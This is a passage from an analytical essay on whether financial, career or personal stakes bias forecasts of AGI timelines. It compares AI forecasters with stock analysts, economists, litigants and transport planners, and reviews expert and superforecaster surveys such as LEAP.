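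The strong version, by contrast, becomes easier to reject. It implies that Musk should have predicted a date around 2050, and that a thirty-year-old in 2026 should expect AGI in about 2076. If that thirty-year-old predicts 2028 instead, the prediction is 48 years earlier than the strong version implies.

Hope could still influence predictions even if the dates don't cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths. Someone who wants AI to save their life would be happy for it to arrive well before then. Dates would cluster just before death only if the evidence pointed to a later date and hope moved each prediction just early enough for the predictor to still be alive. A 30-year-old whose honest estimate is 2040 doesn't need to distort it, but a 76-year-old with the same estimate might be tempted to say 2030.

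A modern test should therefore focus on older or seriously ill forecasters and compare them with healthy younger people who have seen the same evidence. Including thousands of people in their twenties and thirties would mostly add forecasts by people who had no reason to change their predictions out of fear of death.

### Do people who expect AI to be good expect it sooner?

The researcher surveys asked how good respondents expected AI to be and how soon they expected it, which are the two questions needed for the broader test that AI Impacts proposed. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome for humanity and 5% to an extremely bad one. In 2019 the figures were 20% and 2%. Researchers could sort the respondents by how good they expected HLMI to be and compare their dates, but the published averages don't show whether the more hopeful respondents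 gave earlier dates.

Comparing the two years gives only weak evidence about whether hope makes predicted dates earlier. Zhang and colleagues scored the expected outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The average rose from 0.52 to 0.59, a change that could be due to chance, while the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2058 to 2060. If hope made dates earlier, the date should have moved the other way, but both changes are very small.

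A less direct result from 2019 is somewhat stronger evidence against the idea that general enthusiasm for AI shapes predicted dates. Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to predict narrower achievements, such as an AI that writes a bestselling novel. Someone who is hopeful about AI in general should give early dates for these as well as for HLMI. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between the two sets of forecasts. However, each respondent predicted only three of the narrower achievements, and careful thinking about the pace of progress should also produce some correlation. The answers may have been too noisy to reveal either hope or a consistent view of the technology.

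If forecasters who expect good outcomes did turn out to predict earlier dates, their ages could help explain why. Confidence that research is going well should affect forecasts equally at 35 and 75, but the hope of being saved from death should matter much more at 75. So if the gap between optimists' and pessimists' dates were about the same at every age, fear of death would be an unlikely cause. If the gap grew steadily among people in their sixties and seventies, that would be the best evidence yet for the pattern Maes thought she had seen.

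## Do financial and career incentives bias forecasts in other professions?

People who forecast company profits, economic growth or construction costs find out within a few years whether they were right. Researchers can therefore check whose forecasts were wrong, in which direction, and whether employers cared. Incentives matter in all these professions, but their effect depends on what forecasters are rewarded for. Employers with something to sell tend to reward optimism, whereas forecasters who want publicity benefit from unusual forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

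### Wall Street promotes optimists

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on which shares to buy. Many work for brokerages, which earn commission when clients trade. The largest brokerages also help companies sell new shares to the public, which is called underwriting. Optimistic forecasts help both businesses, but a brokerage whose analysts are often wrong may lose its clients' trust.

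Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on analysts' pay, so they counted a move to one of the ten or so most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. They measured optimism by how often an analyst forecast higher earnings than the other analysts covering the same company, and they controlled for accuracy when estimating its effect.

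| Analysts with at least three years' experience | Demotion in a given year | Promotion in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Most optimistic tenth | 38% less likely | 90% more likely |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% less likely (could be chance) | 41% more likely |
| Least accurate tenth | 62% more likely | 52% less likely |

Promotions are rare, so a 90% increase raises the yearly chance only from about 2.7% to about 5%. The most pessimistic tenth did not do significantly worse than other analysts, so unusual optimism helped a career more than unusual pessimism hurt it.

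Accuracy seems to have mattered less when an analyst's own brokerage had underwritten the shares. Among analysts who covered no such companies, the least accurate were about 6 percentage points more likely to be demoted. For analysts with an extra 5% of their companies underwritten by their brokerage, this penalty was about 2 points smaller, and extreme optimism reduced the chance of demotion by about 3 points more. Both differences were only marginally significant. The penalty for inaccuracy also fell for analysts in general during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000, from about 8 points to under 5.

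These figures show which analysts got ahead, but not why they were optimistic. Hong and Kubik cite press reports about Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who couldn't accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave him. After he left, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them. Neither man had to change his opinion for Merrill Lynch's forecasts to become more optimistic. Jessica Taylor made a similar point about funders of AI research, who can end up with the most optimistic applicants even if everyone is sincere.

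Evidence also links conflicts of interest to higher forecasts. Hong and Kubik cite several earlier studies in which analysts were more positive than other analysts about their own brokerage's underwriting clients. But companies may choose underwriters whose analysts already like them, so this doesn't prove that the business relationship changed anyone's forecast.

Other research shows that analysts have reasons besides underwriting to distort their forecasts. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts bias their forecasts to please company managers, who can give them better access to private information. The pattern was the same whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment bank. Some incentives favour pessimism. According to *Analyst forecast consistency*, analysts deliberately forecast low earnings to make their errors more consistent, and consistent analysts are less likely to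 be demoted. Investors can easily correct a forecast that is always five cents too low, which they can't do if it is too high in some years and too low in others.

### Reputation and prizes pull in different directions

An economist who forecasts growth may gain little from growth itself. If she mainly wants clients to think she is well informed, she may keep her forecasts too close to the general view. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth, and she has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 4%. If her evidence is as reliable as the general view, her best estimate is 3%. Clients who trust her to report this honestly can work out that her evidence pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, and that outcome would make her evidence look poor. If she forecasts 2.5% instead, clients who still trust her will conclude that her evidence pointed to 3%, the growth she expects.

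This stops working once clients expect it. They correct for her caution, which gives her a reason to be more cautious still, until they no longer trust precise figures from her. She can then tell them only something vague, such as whether growth will be above or below average. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a version of this theory in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but they also behaved in two ways it doesn't predict. If uncertainty has the same effect on AI experts, the wish to look well informed should distort forecasts of when AGI will arrive less than it distorts forecasts on which most people already agree.

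A contest with a single prize pushes forecasters away from the consensus instead. If twenty economists all forecast 3% growth and are right, they share the prize. Someone who forecasts 4% is less likely to be right, but would win the whole prize if they were.

Many economists are in a contest like this, because magazines and newsletters single out whoever made the best forecast for the previous year. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled what happens when employers pay for both accuracy and publicity:

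expected pay = base pay − s × (m − x)² + b × P × f(x) ÷ n(x)

Here x is the economist's forecast, m is the average growth rate that everyone expects, f(x) is the probability that x is right, and n(x) is the number of economists who forecast x. P is the value of the publicity, which the winners share, and s and b are the weights the employer puts on accuracy and publicity.

If economists care only about publicity, they spread out until no forecast offers a better chance of it than any other. Suppose 100 economists agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. Forty will then forecast 2%, twenty each will forecast 1% and 3%, and ten each will forecast 0% and 4%. Their forecasts differ even though they hold the same beliefs about growth. The average forecast is still 2%, because if too many economists chose forecasts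 on one side, some could get more publicity by switching to the other.

To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms and other organisations had given to a newsletter over twenty years. Forecasts from independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Those from industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. The consensus was also more accurate than 37 of the 38 forecasters with long records. That fits the model, but it would also happen if forecasters made different honest mistakes that cancelled out.

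A stake in the outcome can affect economists' forecasts too. According to Laster and colleagues, Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts were biased towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito couldn't tell whether this was wishful thinking or deliberate. Laster and colleagues found no such bias in growth forecasts, but they had no clear way to tell which firms benefit a lot from growth and which benefit little.

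Career stage may also affect forecasters' willingness to disagree with their peers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. His data came from Business Week's yearly forecasts between 1971 and 1992, which included 118 economists, according to The University of Chicago Magazine.

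But Lamont's result may depend on the survey. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated his test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, got contradictory results, and linked them to a difference in method between the surveys. Unlike the survey Lamont used, the Philadelphia survey is anonymous, which could matter because forecasters can't gain fame from a bold answer. Most surveys of AI researchers are anonymous too, which should weaken any pressure to stand out or blend in.

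If older AI experts make bolder predictions in public, their predicted dates should be more scattered than younger experts' dates, but not necessarily earlier on average. The near-zero correlation between age and horizon in the MIRI dataset therefore doesn't rule out this effect. To test for it, researchers would have to compare how far older and younger people's dates fall from the typical date predicted at the time.

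### How taking a side changes a prediction

Researchers can't randomly assign incentives to working analysts and economists. In an experiment published as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues instead randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each participant predicted how much a real judge had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if the prediction was within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and paid "legal fees" for every five minutes that passed without one.

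*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that across a series of experiments with this design, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'. In the control group of the paper's own experiment, made up of 26 pairs of business students, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants'. That gap is about 71% of the $30,560 the judge actually awarded, although both sides had read the same evidence and had a reason to be accurate.

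In the 1995 experiment, half the pairs learned their roles before reading the case. The others learned them only after reading it and predicting the award, so their predictions couldn't favour their own side. Pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely similar results. Timing probably matters because people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute the bias to how people evaluate information.

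Law students develop the same bias quickly. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned students to argue for one side in a mock Supreme Court case. After at most 40 minutes with the case, more than 50% of the petitioner's representatives predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than 20% of the other side's. Students who played the judges were in between. The students predicted who would win, and such predictions tend to show more bias than probability estimates do.

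However, preparing an argument may change which facts seem important without people noticing, so this bias may not be wishful thinking. Spamann notes that it remains after people give up their role and no longer have a motive to favour that side. In two experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, people who had first acted as advocates were still biased when they later had to judge impartially.

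If jobs in AI have a similar effect, people who leave an AI company could keep predicting early dates long after selling their shares. Their predictions after leaving therefore can't show whether they expected early dates before they joined or came to expect them at the company.

Babcock and colleagues reduced the gap by asking both sides to list the weaknesses in their own case. The remaining gap of $4,676 could easily be due to chance, and 96% of pairs settled instead of 65%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. Spamann tried a different simple remedy on the law students, and it failed to remove the bias.

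### Did the planners lie?

Planners who want approval for a railway have an obvious reason to make it look cheap and popular. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, published in 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates were systematically too low. Crikey's *Why do transport projects always run over cost estimates* (2013) summarises Flyvbjerg's figures for rail, where costs were 44.7% higher than planned on average and passenger numbers 51.4% lower. A railway with both of these errors would cost almost three times as much per passenger as its planners had promised:

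1.447 ÷ 0.486 = 2.98

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that the low cost estimates were best explained by "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". If the errors were honest, planners should sometimes have overestimated costs by as much as they underestimated them, and should have improved with experience, but they did neither.

But forecasters can keep repeating their errors without lying. The football fans in Massey and colleagues' study were just as biased after four months of weekly results, and they had no reason to deceive anyone. A comment in Access Magazine (2016) argues that planners first convince themselves that a project is worthwhile and then "subconsciously come up with just the right" estimates. Flyvbjerg (2022) discusses both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as causes of bad forecasts.

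Some of the overruns could also come from how projects are chosen. Suppose ten proposed railways would each cost $1 billion, and their planners make honest errors, so the estimates range from $700 million to $1.3 billion. If the government builds the three with the lowest estimates, all three will probably go over budget, even though the ten estimates were correct on average.

Road forecasts don't fit a simple theory that forecasters exaggerate when they benefit from it. People who want a new road also benefit from predicting heavy traffic, yet Crikey reports that actual traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average. Either road planners had weaker incentives to exaggerate than rail planners did, or something else outweighed those incentives.

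Statistical tests often can't tell an irrational forecaster from one who has good reason to prefer errors in one direction, as Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed. Suppose an AI safety researcher thinks that being surprised by AGI a year early is three times as bad as preparing for it a year too soon. The best date for that researcher to plan around is the one by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving, because the two kinds of error then balance:

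25% × 3 = 75% × 1

If the researcher gives this date when asked for a timeline, it will look biased to anyone who assumes it means a 50% chance, even though the researcher has neither lied nor misjudged the evidence. Asking for several dates, such as those for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, would prevent this confusion. Finding out whether a planner who gave a low estimate believed it would still require private estimates or internal documents from the time.

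### Where AI forecasting is different

Each of these professions resembles AI forecasting in some ways, but none has all the features that matter.

| Profession | What AI forecasting shares with it | What AI forecasting lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Some employers gain from optimism, and outsiders need companies to give them information | Frequent results that reveal who is accurate |
| Economists | Striking predictions attract publicity | A new winner every year and an agreed measure of the outcome |
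| Litigants | People work for one side and interpret ambiguous evidence | Randomly assigned roles, identical evidence and a judge's ruling |
| Project planners | Investors commit money long before the result | Hundreds of finished projects to compare with a new forecast |

Accuracy helped stock analysts' careers because their employers could compare forecasts with actual earnings every year. Someone who predicts AGI for 2045 can't show that the date was accurate until then. If employers of AI forecasters also like optimism, it should help forecasters' careers more than it helped analysts', unless employers judge forecasters by their record on shorter-term questions, such as how well next year's models will perform.

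AI forecasters also work for employers with different interests. Almost any brokerage benefits from a higher earnings forecast, but an early AGI date may help one organisation raise money and embarrass another. Opposite biases could therefore cancel out when researchers pool AI forecasts, leaving no bias on average even if most of the forecasts were biased.

Publicity may bias predictions of when transformative AI will arrive more than it biases growth forecasts. In Laster and colleagues' model, the average growth forecast stays accurate because economists can win attention by being right on either side of the consensus. An AI forecaster who predicts 2028 could be famous that year, while one who predicts 2070 may not live to be proved right. Publicity should therefore pull predictions earlier, unless forecasters expect to lose about as much by being wrong. Economists lost little by being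 wrong, because journalists had little reason to draw attention to the worst forecasts.

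## Do AI forecasts differ by employer, field and financial interest?

Employers' interests influenced which stock analysts advanced in their careers, so people at AI companies might give different forecasts from academics, policy researchers and superforecasters. These groups differ a lot in their public statements but much less in surveys. The leaders of AI companies expect faster progress than nearly everyone who answers surveys.

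### A misread spreadsheet

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts in the MIRI dataset gave similar dates for AI's arrival. This suggested that working on AI has little effect on people's forecasts, whether through knowledge or self-interest. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert.

Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how people arrived at their predictions. The column seems to have covered both experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. In it, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Both men agreed that their finding rested on a mistake.

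The paper therefore partly compared people with themselves. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups, because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions but not others. It also counted some AI researchers, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, as non-experts. Grace found only about ten obvious misplacements of this kind among the 95 predictions, so the column gave some information about expertise, but too little to support the paper's conclusion.

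Armstrong then compared the four groups into which AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions. If those are the sizes, the 13% in the last row is a single prediction, and the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 7 out of 13 against 6 out of 22, which could be due to chance.

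If the pattern is real, it fits the suspicion that people who gain from early AGI predict it earlier. AGI researchers need funders to believe AGI is achievable, and futurists need audiences, while other AI researchers can have good careers even if AGI is a century away. But people who already expected AGI soon had more reason to become AGI researchers or futurists, so the pattern could appear even if their stakes didn't bias their predictions.

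Armstrong also thought that every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. This fits the idea that forecasters choose dates far enough off to be safe. But a failed prediction would embarrass AGI researchers at least as much as other AI researchers, so the wish for a safe date doesn't explain why AGI researchers chose this range twice as often.

### Researchers at different conferences

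Surveys, which also include people who never make public predictions, show smaller differences between groups. Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of that, and how good or bad the long-run outcome would be.

| Group | Median date for HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Average chance of an extremely good outcome | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
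|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at AGI conferences | 2040 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 8% |

The AGI group's date was ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers' date. This gap is about half as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset. The four groups agreed more closely on when HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, all giving dates between 2020 and 2024.

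Self-selection is a more natural explanation for the AGI group's answers than wishful thinking alone. Its members gave an extremely bad outcome three times the probability that the most-cited researchers did, but gave an extremely good outcome only a slightly higher probability. They seem to have expected AI to matter more, for better or worse, and people who believe that have an obvious reason to attend an AGI conference.

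In the 2016 survey, the typical forecasts of researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America differed by 44 years, which could easily distort a comparison of employers. Suppose half of a company's researchers had studied in Asia and half in North America, while at a university a quarter had studied in Asia and three quarters in North America. If each person gave the typical answer for the region where they had studied, 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America, the average wait would be 52 years at the company and 63 at the university. The company would look 11 years more optimistic even if salaries and shares had no effect on anyone's forecast.

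### LEAP compares the professions

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking the same people from several professions new questions every month for three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

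After three rounds, LEAP's organisers compared the four expert professions in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would be expected to do so by chance if the professions did not differ. The extra 12 may mean little, because the same people answered all the questions, so a few unusual members of one profession could produce several significant results.

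This counts against the common belief that AI company staff are much more optimistic than economists. But LEAP's industry group is a poor proxy for people with large financial stakes in AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 20 of the group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave dates ten years earlier than everyone else, and the other 56 gave the same dates as forecasters outside the group, the group's average would be only 2.6 years earlier, and the comparison could easily miss the effect.

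The questions also covered topics such as how many working hours AI will assist in 2030. Two people can agree about that and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

### Superforecasters have less to gain

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they earned that title through accurate forecasts, mostly in geopolitical tournaments, and few probably depend on AI for a living. If self-interest leads experts to predict dates that are much too early, superforecasters should predict later ones.

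In LEAP's first three rounds, superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

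A three-year gap in AGI dates is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty. They put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so 2050 is not the year by which a typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not:

80% × 50% = 40%

The overall chance would reach 50% around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be later than when AGI arrives.

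Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The experts may have been reluctant to abandon their earlier views, though the same news may have surprised the superforecasters more because their first ratings were lower.

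This makes it hard to explain the experts' dates mainly by what they stand to gain. But the superforecasters read the same test results and company announcements as everyone else, so exaggerated evidence from companies could make their dates earlier too.

Optimism about AI could still explain some of the differences. About 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and the public gave the latest. With only three groups, this pattern could be a coincidence, and the public may have given a later date because it knows less about AI.

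### Company leaders are further out than their staff

The clearest gap in these surveys is between the experts and the leaders of AI companies. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected something that could reasonably be called AGI in perhaps five to ten years, and several rivals gave earlier dates. The medians from LEAP's spring 2026 survey imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

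Forecasts of unemployment also differ. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Karger and colleagues asked AI experts, about half of them company staff, what unemployment would be in 2050 if AI surpassed humans at most tasks by 2030. Their median answer was 8%.

Leaders have much larger shareholdings than most of their staff, so financial self-interest would produce this gap. They also speak for the company to investors, customers and possible recruits, whereas an engineer doesn't raise money by giving an early date in a survey. But leaders may know more about models that the public hasn't seen, and people who expected AI to change everything within a few years had more reason to found an AI company.

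Senior researchers at the same companies would be a better comparison, because they can see the same unreleased models. If they privately gave later dates than their bosses, inside knowledge could not explain the gap. Forecasts from a mixed group of company staff and policy researchers can't settle this, nor can a few quotations from the boldest leaders.

### How company staff compare with economists

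Karger and colleagues ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026, with a final sample of 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was to best match reality. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

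On average, economists gave this scenario a 14.0% chance, AI experts 16.1%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The AI experts' average combines answers from company staff and policy researchers. LEAP asked about the same scenarios in February 2026, so the two surveys can be compared directly.

| Group | Median chance of rapid progress, Karger and colleagues | Middle half of answers | Median chance of rapid progress, LEAP | Middle half of answers |
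|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 7–20% | 20% | 10–30% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 15% | 5–20% | 23% | 12–30% |
| Computer scientists | – | – | 15% | 10–25% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 5–15% | 15% | 10–28% |
| Public | 19% | 5–25% | 20% | 15–29% |

Economists' forecasts differed more between the two surveys than they differed from AI experts' forecasts within either survey. LEAP's respondents answered slightly later on average and were recruited differently, and both probably contributed to the gap. Comparing company staff in one survey with economists in the other could therefore make a difference between the surveys look like an effect of people's jobs.

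Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. On average, AI experts gave the slow scenario a 38.1% chance and economists gave it 38.6%, but a quarter of the AI experts put it at 16.5% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Their report is a review with no survey of its own, but the observation fits these figures. Colleagues usually have similar financial interests, so those interests can't explain most of the disagreement between them.

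But a stake could still shift a whole group's forecasts by a few years. If every employee of a company moved their forecast two years earlier, the forecasts would be just as spread out as before. Comparing groups would also miss a bias that all of them share. If company announcements made the forecasts of staff, economists, policy researchers and the public too early by the same amount, the groups would still agree.

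Combining company staff with policy researchers could also hide a difference between them. If the 27 company staff gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance on average, the 25 policy researchers would have to average about 12% for the combined figure to be 16.1%. That eight-point gap would be larger than any difference between groups that Karger and colleagues report for this scenario.

Their analysis of written explanations does separate the two, and it gives little support to the idea that company staff use their forecasts to promote AI. When forecasting productivity, company staff and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did. Policy researchers were the most likely to mention an AI investment bubble when forecasting economic growth. The analysis shows which considerations people wrote down, not how much weight they gave them,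 but staff who only wanted to promote AI would have little reason to mention diminishing returns.

### Fields disagree more about what AI will do to the economy

Economists and AI experts differed more about AI's effects than about its progress. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Without that assumption, the median forecasts were 2.5% and 3.0%.

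Forecasts of transformative AI depend on AI's expected economic effects, so economists and AI experts could give different dates for it even if they agreed about AGI. Self-interest could explain part of the gap between the two groups, because people at AI companies gain if customers and investors expect large effects. Professional training is at least as plausible an explanation. In their written answers, the economists often compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

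AI experts also disagreed among themselves much more than economists did. The middle half of the AI experts' growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10.0%, while the economists' ran from 3.0% to 4.5%. Many AI experts gave forecasts like the economists', which would be odd if a shared interest in AI's success were the main reason for the AI experts' higher median.

The survey may have made the groups' forecasts more similar. It showed everyone charts of past economic growth, which Karger and colleagues suspect moved forecasts towards the historical figures. People who read the same background material before answering will probably disagree less than they normally would.

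Profession is also only a rough guide to financial interest. An economist may own shares in chipmakers, a company engineer may have sold their shares, and a policy researcher's salary may depend on a donor who worries about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Eliezer Yudkowsky accused of influencing other people's timelines, paid for this survey. To learn whether shares affect forecasts, researchers need to ask respondents how much of their wealth depends on AI companies.

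### Who agrees to answer?

Similar answers from different professions mean less if the people who reply are unrepresentative of their profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They sent about 2,200 invitations to company staff, including some duplicates, and 30 people finished it (about 1.4%). By contrast, 38 of the 54 superforecasters took part. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour, which may not have attracted the busiest or best-paid people at AI companies.

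With a response rate this low, differences in who replies could greatly distort the results. Suppose half of company staff expect rapid progress, and 1.8% of them reply, compared with 0.9% of their colleagues. The overall response rate would be about 1.4%, as it was in the survey, but two thirds of the replies would come from people who expect rapid progress. If the two groups' response rates were reversed, only one third would. We can't tell from the overall response rate which of these happened, if either did.

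Researchers can correct for some differences between people who reply to a survey and people who don't, if they know enough about those who don't. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation list. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to replies from underrepresented kinds of economists, and this barely changed the results. They did not do the same for company staff because the sample was too small. Even for economists, the correction works only if those who replied have similar views to those with the same experience and region who didn't.

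Müller and Bostrom tried to question people who had not responded to their survey, because they had worried that anyone who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would ignore it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, gave them good reason to worry when he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Response rates were 65% among people at the AGI conferences, 29% among the most-cited researchers and 10% in the Greek association.

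Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random who had not replied to their survey, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and pressed them for answers by personal email. Three replied. The two highly cited researchers expected HLMI about 25 years earlier than their group's median, while the one person from the philosophy conference expected it decades later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that people who hadn't replied expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was too small to be confident. The strongest sceptics may well have been among the 25 people who still did not answer.

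A survey about conscious machines suggests that a sample with many enthusiasts doesn't always produce an unusually early date. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience would exist. They recruited partly through groups that study the subject, and warned that their sample probably had too many people who think such machines are likely or important. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2050, the same median date as in a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers that Caviola and Saad cite. The agreement isn't conclusive, because Caviola and Saad counted only machines with roughly a human's capacity for welfare. On an identical question, their respondents might have given an earlier date than the AI researchers.

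### People who leave AI companies

If a salary or shares make people predict AGI too early, their dates might become later after they leave. But individual cases reveal little about this, as two former OpenAI researchers show. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, and critics of the companies can cite him as someone who is now free to be honest. Daniel Kokotajlo kept predicting early dates after he left, so the critics' opponents can reply that he does so without an AI company's salary.

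Neither man's current forecast shows whether leaving OpenAI changed his mind. Testing that would require his forecasts from before and after he left, and forecasts from similar colleagues who stayed. Suppose a researcher's forecast moves from 2029 to 2032 in the year after she leaves, while her former colleagues' forecasts move from 2029 to 2031. Most of her change probably came from news that everyone heard, and her departure could account for only about one year of it.

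Leaving might not have caused even that extra year. She may have left because she had begun to doubt that AGI was close. Someone else may leave because they think it is very close and dangerous. In both cases the belief leads to the departure, so people who leave could make different forecasts from those who stay even if salaries never influenced anyone's forecast.

Leaving an AI company may not remove the stake either. Former employees can keep their shares, start a rival company or build a reputation on a particular forecast, as Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. Any bias could also outlast the job, as it did in the mock legal cases.

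People who give up valuable shares on principle have shown that money doesn't determine what they say, but they may want to justify the sacrifice. If they left to warn about AI, a distant date would make the sacrifice look less necessary. Employees who sell shares to buy a house would make a better test of financial bias, because they have less reason to defend the decision and may not have changed their minds about AI at all.

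A convincing study would also need many more people. Suppose individual forecasts change by different amounts over a year, with a standard deviation of five years, and leaving a company makes people's dates two years later on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% significance test, researchers would need about this many people who left, and the same number who stayed:

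2 × (2.8 × 5 ÷ 2)² = 98

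## Have AI forecasters erred in the direction of their interests?

Some past forecasts can already be checked against events, so they can help show whether the people who predict the earliest dates know more than everyone else or are only more hopeful. Differences between professions' forecasts can't show this. If personal stakes lead people to predict earlier dates, those who gain from fast progress should have been too early more often than those who answered the same question with nothing to gain.

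Suppose an AI company's staff predicted in 2020 that a machine would pass some exam in 2024, and forecasters with no stake predicted 2028. The staff would look well informed if a machine passed in 2024 and biased if it passed in 2028. One exam can't show which they are, but a long series of them could. Better-informed people should be closer to the truth whether progress is fast or slow, while people who merely lean towards optimism will do well only when progress is fast.

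### Arrival dates that have already failed

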